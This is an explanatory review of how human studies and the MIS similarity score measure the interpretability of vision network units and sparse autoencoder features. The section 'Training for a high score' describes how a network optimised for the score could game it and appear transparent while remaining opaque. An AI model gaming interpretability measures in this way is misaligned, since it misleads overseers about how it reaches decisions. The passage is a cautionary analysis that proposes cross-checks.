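The network scored above chance even before training, when its weights were random. Its units seemed to depend heavily on colour, so each unit's top images looked alike. A score somewhat above 0.5 is therefore not evidence that a unit has learned a useful feature.

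After the first epoch, the average score jumped to about 0.93, higher than for any finished model in the survey. It then declined for the rest of training while accuracy rose. Most of the early jump came from later layers, and the earliest layers did not improve.

The preprint by Zimmermann and colleagues attributed the jump mainly to the last BatchNorm layer in each network block, but the final version omits this. Part of the effect may be an artefact. Programmers often set the scale of these layers to zero at the start of training, so their units give the same output for every image until the first updates.

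#### Why might the score fall?

In the final version, Zimmermann and colleagues propose that the network first learns very simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, because these improve its performance fastest. A blue picture, for example, is more likely to show a fish. People recognise such features easily. Later in training, the network replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise.

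The paper's evidence for this is a set of images for a few units, which the researchers picked because their scores dropped sharply. The images that most activate these units share an obvious visual feature after the first epoch, but the common element is less clear after the last. Because the researchers selected the units this way, the images show that the proposed change can happen but not how common it is. They describe the idea as a hypothesis and say they have no definite answer.

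Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) provide independent support in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*. They also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and extracted 10,000 features from the layer before the output, each a direction in activation space. They rated a feature as more complex if a simple linear readout could recover it only from later layers. Colours and lines were among the simple features, and whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. Complex features tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between complexity and time of appearance.

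This fits the idea that simple features come first, but it doesn't explain the long decline in the MIS. Fel and colleagues found that average complexity rose quickly and then levelled off, whereas the MIS kept falling. The 1% of features that mattered most for the network's decisions became simpler over time. The study's complexity measure also describes how much computation a feature takes, which is different from how hard it is for people to recognise. Most people would easily recognise whiskers, for example, even if a network needs a lot of computation to detect them.

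Superposition could also explain the decline. The network may learn more features as training goes on and have to fit them into the same number of units. The experiment can't distinguish this from a shift towards more complex features, and it covered only one network.

The training run helps with interpreting the survey. The network's architecture, number of parameters and training images stayed the same, but its score fell as it became more accurate. Accuracy and interpretability can therefore be negatively related without any change in model or dataset size.

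## Does a high score mean that a person understands the unit?

All of the survey's results come from a program choosing between two images. They are relevant to human understanding only if a person who chooses correctly also knows what the unit responds to, and people can choose correctly without knowing that.

### Choosing by elimination

Sometimes the negative images reveal the answer. In an example from Colin and colleagues, these images make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector, although it is hard to say what the positive images have in common.

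To test how well people can do by elimination, the researchers kept the negative explanations but replaced the positive ones with images from the middle of the unit's range (rank 25,000 out of 50,000), which carry almost no information about the unit. If the task measured only understanding of the unit, accuracy should have fallen to 50%. It was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants, 95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32 (46 participants, 51.3% to 55.9%).

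Colin and colleagues conclude that raw accuracy cannot be compared between models. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, because ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 is 23 points above its own.

The reversal depends on subtracting the baseline from each score. If people use elimination only when the positive images don't help, it makes more sense to divide each gain by the gap between the baseline and 100%. The results are then nearly equal, at 23/40, or 57.5%, for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4, or 56.9%, for ViT-B/32. Both baselines also have a margin of error of about 2 points, so the control is good evidence that the shortcut exists but weak evidence about which model is easier to understand.

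Elimination also can't account for most of people's success. On ResNet-50, participants scored 10 points above chance with the negative images alone and 33 points above chance with the full set. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, an earlier study by the same group (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), tried to remove the shortcut by choosing negative images with the same ImageNet labels as the positive ones, or closely related labels. Accuracy on ResNet-50 units was 78.8% without this control and 76.2% with it. The researchers looked through the trials and judged that the control had only partly worked, so the true effect of the shortcut may be larger than this drop.

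The MIS leaves the same shortcut open. Rearranging the terms of its formula makes this visible:

Δ₊ − Δ₋ = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)]

The first bracket compares the two queries with the positive explanations, and the second compares them with the negative ones. In the earlier worked example, the brackets are 0.27 and 0.17. If the positive images were uninformative, the first would drop to about zero, but the second alone would still give a probability of σ(0.17/0.16) = 0.74.

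The control tested people and not the MIS, so the claim that the shortcut inflates real scores is an inference. Computing the MIS with mid-range images in place of the positive ones would test it directly and easily. The result would also help interpret the correlation of 0.80 between the MIS and the human scores. If people and the program both rely on elimination for some units, their scores will agree on those units even though nobody understands them.

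### Between the extremes

A unit's score depends on 400 of about 1.28 million training images (0.03%), all from the two ends of the unit's activation range. The MIS fell when Zimmermann and colleagues took the query images from the 2nd and 98th percentiles, as people's accuracy did on the harder versions of the task. A high score may therefore not hold for the rest of the range.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) makes a related point about written descriptions of neurons. Researchers usually check a description by asking people whether it fits the images that activate the neuron most. This measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that fit the description. It doesn't test whether other images that fit the description also activate the neuron.

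Suppose a unit responds only to red sports cars. The description "cars" fits all its top images, but most cars don't activate it. A participant who believes that the unit detects cars will still correctly choose a red sports car over a meadow every time, so the forced-choice task can't reveal the mistake. Revealing it would require near misses, such as a blue van, but the task uses the least activating images in the whole dataset, which will rarely be near misses.

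Oikarinen and colleagues instead measure the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across the whole dataset. Labelling every image for one neuron and one description would cost about $600, so they use a vision-language model to pick the most informative images for people to label. They also allow for mistakes when combining the answers, since their workers were wrong about 13% of the time. These steps reduced the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.

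Calculating the MIS with queries from other parts of a unit's activation range would partly answer this objection, and would take almost no extra work. Reporting the score at several percentiles would show how quickly it falls as the images become less extreme. However, people's answers on less extreme images exist only for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, so researchers have little human data for checking these scores on other models.

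### Is a single unit the right thing to score?

If a network represents clear features as combinations of units, a low score may be correct for a single unit but misleading about the network. The MIS can also be applied to these combinations, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one way to find them.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on two layers. In a GoogLeNet layer whose units had an average MIS of 0.912, neither a standard SAE nor a gated SAE clearly improved the score. That average was already higher than any whole model's in the survey, so there was little room for improvement. In a ResNet-50 layer with an average of 0.854, an SAE with ten times as many features as the layer has units reached 0.922. As the features became sparser, with the number active at once falling from 233 to 35, the average MIS rose from 0.892 to about 0.92 and then levelled off.

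Unlike these tests, the 2024 study by Colin and colleagues involved people. They took 80 units from each of two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and the older VGG16. For each unit, they collected the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorization to break the whole layer's activations on those images into ten recurring patterns. They kept the pattern that was most often the strongest as a "dictionary" feature. Participants then did the forced-choice task with either the original units or the dictionary features.

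| Model and negative images | Single units | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary negative images | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, negative images with matched labels | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, negative images with matched labels | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with dictionary features in all three experiments, and the features mattered at least as much to the networks' decisions as the units did. The gains were 4 to 9 points, below the 10-point threshold the 2023 team had set for a difference that matters in practice. The comparison also favours the dictionary somewhat, because the researchers tested only the most common of the ten patterns. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey and colleagues, 2025) used another method and similarly found that principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations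 vary most, were significantly more interpretable than neurons.

With dictionary features, ResNet-50 scored higher than VGG16. In the 2024 survey, which scored single units, VGG16 had the higher average MIS (0.893 against 0.874). Colin and colleagues say that these results contradict each other, but the two studies agree on single units, where their own participants also did slightly better with VGG16, though not significantly so. The new finding is that the ranking can change depending on what is measured, which is a problem for anyone who reads the survey as a ranking of whole networks.

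#### A similar score for sparse autoencoders

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) also uses image similarity to rate features. Its MonoSemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. The score uses no negative explanations, so it has no elimination shortcut, and it uses the whole range of activations.

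In five layers of a CLIP model, the best original unit scored 0.01. The best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the SAE had as many features as the layer had units, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. Much of this jump probably comes from how the score averages the similarity between images. An ordinary unit has some activation for nearly every image, so its score is close to the similarity of two random photographs. An SAE feature is inactive for most images, so only the few that activate it count toward its score.

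Pach and colleagues' comparison with people is more informative. They showed participants two grids of 16 top images and asked which grid's images looked more alike and focused on the same thing. Over 1,000 questions, the majority choice matched the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores were less than 0.1 apart and 93.5% when they were 0.8 to 0.9 apart, so the overall figure depends heavily on which features are compared. A similarity measure could also match these answers more easily than those in the forced-choice task, because participants only judged whether images looked alike and did not have to predict the response to a new image.

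In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained 27 SAEs on different models and datasets and found that two such measures, Pach's score and an "autointerpretability" score, were not strongly correlated. For the autointerpretability score, a language model describes a feature from captions of image patches, then uses the description to predict the feature's activations on other patches. A small user study gave this score some support (r = 0.62), but the study covered only two features and 14 usable images, and the confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

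Part of the disagreement may come from the formula printed in Pach's paper, which divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. This would push the score of any rarely active feature towards zero. Pach and colleagues found that sparser features score higher, whereas Chiaburu and colleagues report scores between 0.0004 and 0.106, with the lowest for the sparsest SAEs. Such low scores would be expected if Chiaburu's team used the printed formula. They did not test the MIS, so their result is a reason to check it on SAE features but not evidence that it fails on them.

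### Training for a high score

Zimmermann and colleagues hope that someone will find a differentiable version of the MIS, which developers could use to train models to be interpretable. The current score can't be used this way directly. The network affects it only by determining which images rank highest and lowest for each unit, and most small changes to the weights leave those images the same. Training therefore gets no signal about which way to adjust the weights.

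In the same paper, Zimmermann and colleagues warn that if this works, developers may optimise a measure that never fully matches human judgment and end up with models that "ace our metric" while people still can't follow how those models reach decisions. They say this could become a safety risk if people took a high MIS as a sign that a model was transparent and trustworthy.

The task's weaknesses suggest how this might happen. A network could raise its score by making each unit's weakly activating images look alike, or by having units respond consistently at the very top of their activation range and haphazardly below it. It could also detect only simple features, such as colours, which may explain ResNet-50's high score early in training. The paper shows four units whose MIS is higher than their score from human participants, three of them from DenseNet-201, and optimisation could produce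 more units like these.

A sensible safeguard would be to train on one measure and check the result with another. If a network trained for a high MIS also did better on tests where people point to a feature or describe it, gaming would be a less likely explanation for its high score. The 2024 paper did not train any model on the score, so the warning is still hypothetical.

### Asking people to point and describe

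The main study by Colin and colleagues introduced two such tasks in 2026. Neither offers a second query image to rule out. Participants see a synthetic image of a feature, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps of where the feature is active in them. They then do one of the following:

- **Localizability:** they click where they expect the feature to be active in a new image. The score compares the click with that image's heatmap, with 50 as chance and 100 as the best possible.
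- **Semanticity:** they describe the feature in their own words. One measure, plausibility, is how well a vision-language model matches the description to the feature's top images. The other, agreement, is how similar different people's descriptions are.

The researchers tested SAE features from the last layer of six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. Two models had learned from labelled images (supervised training). The other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data as a starting point for many tasks.

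| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. The comparison with the smaller ViT-S is less certain. When the researchers rescored the clicks with a different kind of heatmap, ViT-B stayed first but ViT-S fell behind DINOv3 and CLIP. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their performance. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, which came last on localizability and agreement.

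The best predictor of interpretability was locality, meaning how far a feature's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image. Across the six models, its rank correlation was 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. When a feature is diffuse, people have to guess what the highlighted areas share. The first two correlations need some caution because the researchers used the same kind of heatmap to measure locality, score the clicks and crop the images for plausibility. Agreement is scored without heatmaps, but its correlation was only just significant (p = 0.048). DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost 9 points higher on localizability than DINOv2. This is consistent with locality making features easier to interpret, but it compares only one pair of models.

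Models that matched people's broad judgments of similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, tended to be more interpretable. There was no clear link between interpretability and matching people's fine visual judgments. One test of fine judgments used NIGHTS, the dataset DreamSim was trained on, but the finding is about the models under study, so it isn't evidence against using DreamSim to measure similarity in the MIS.

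#### Does this contradict the survey?

Colin and colleagues describe interpretability and task performance as "largely orthogonal", whereas the survey found a negative correlation between accuracy and MIS. The two differ mostly in wording, because the 2026 correlations with ImageNet accuracy were also negative. The correlation for localizability was −0.48 (p = 0.33), with a rough 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to +0.5, so the data are compatible both with no relationship and with one as strong as the survey's. The correlations with performance at image segmentation (labelling each part of a picture) were more negative, between −0.54 and −0.77, but also not significant. Only the correlations with performance at grouping the parts of an object were near zero.

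The studies also measured different things. One measured SAE features from the last layer, and the other measured single units from nearly all layers. Colin and colleagues did not compute the MIS for their features, so their data can't be used to tell whether people can locate or describe high-scoring features. Their clearest addition is the comparison of five ViT-B-sized models with nearly the same design. Localizability ranged from 71 to 86 among these models, so differences in training can matter a good deal even when scale does not change.
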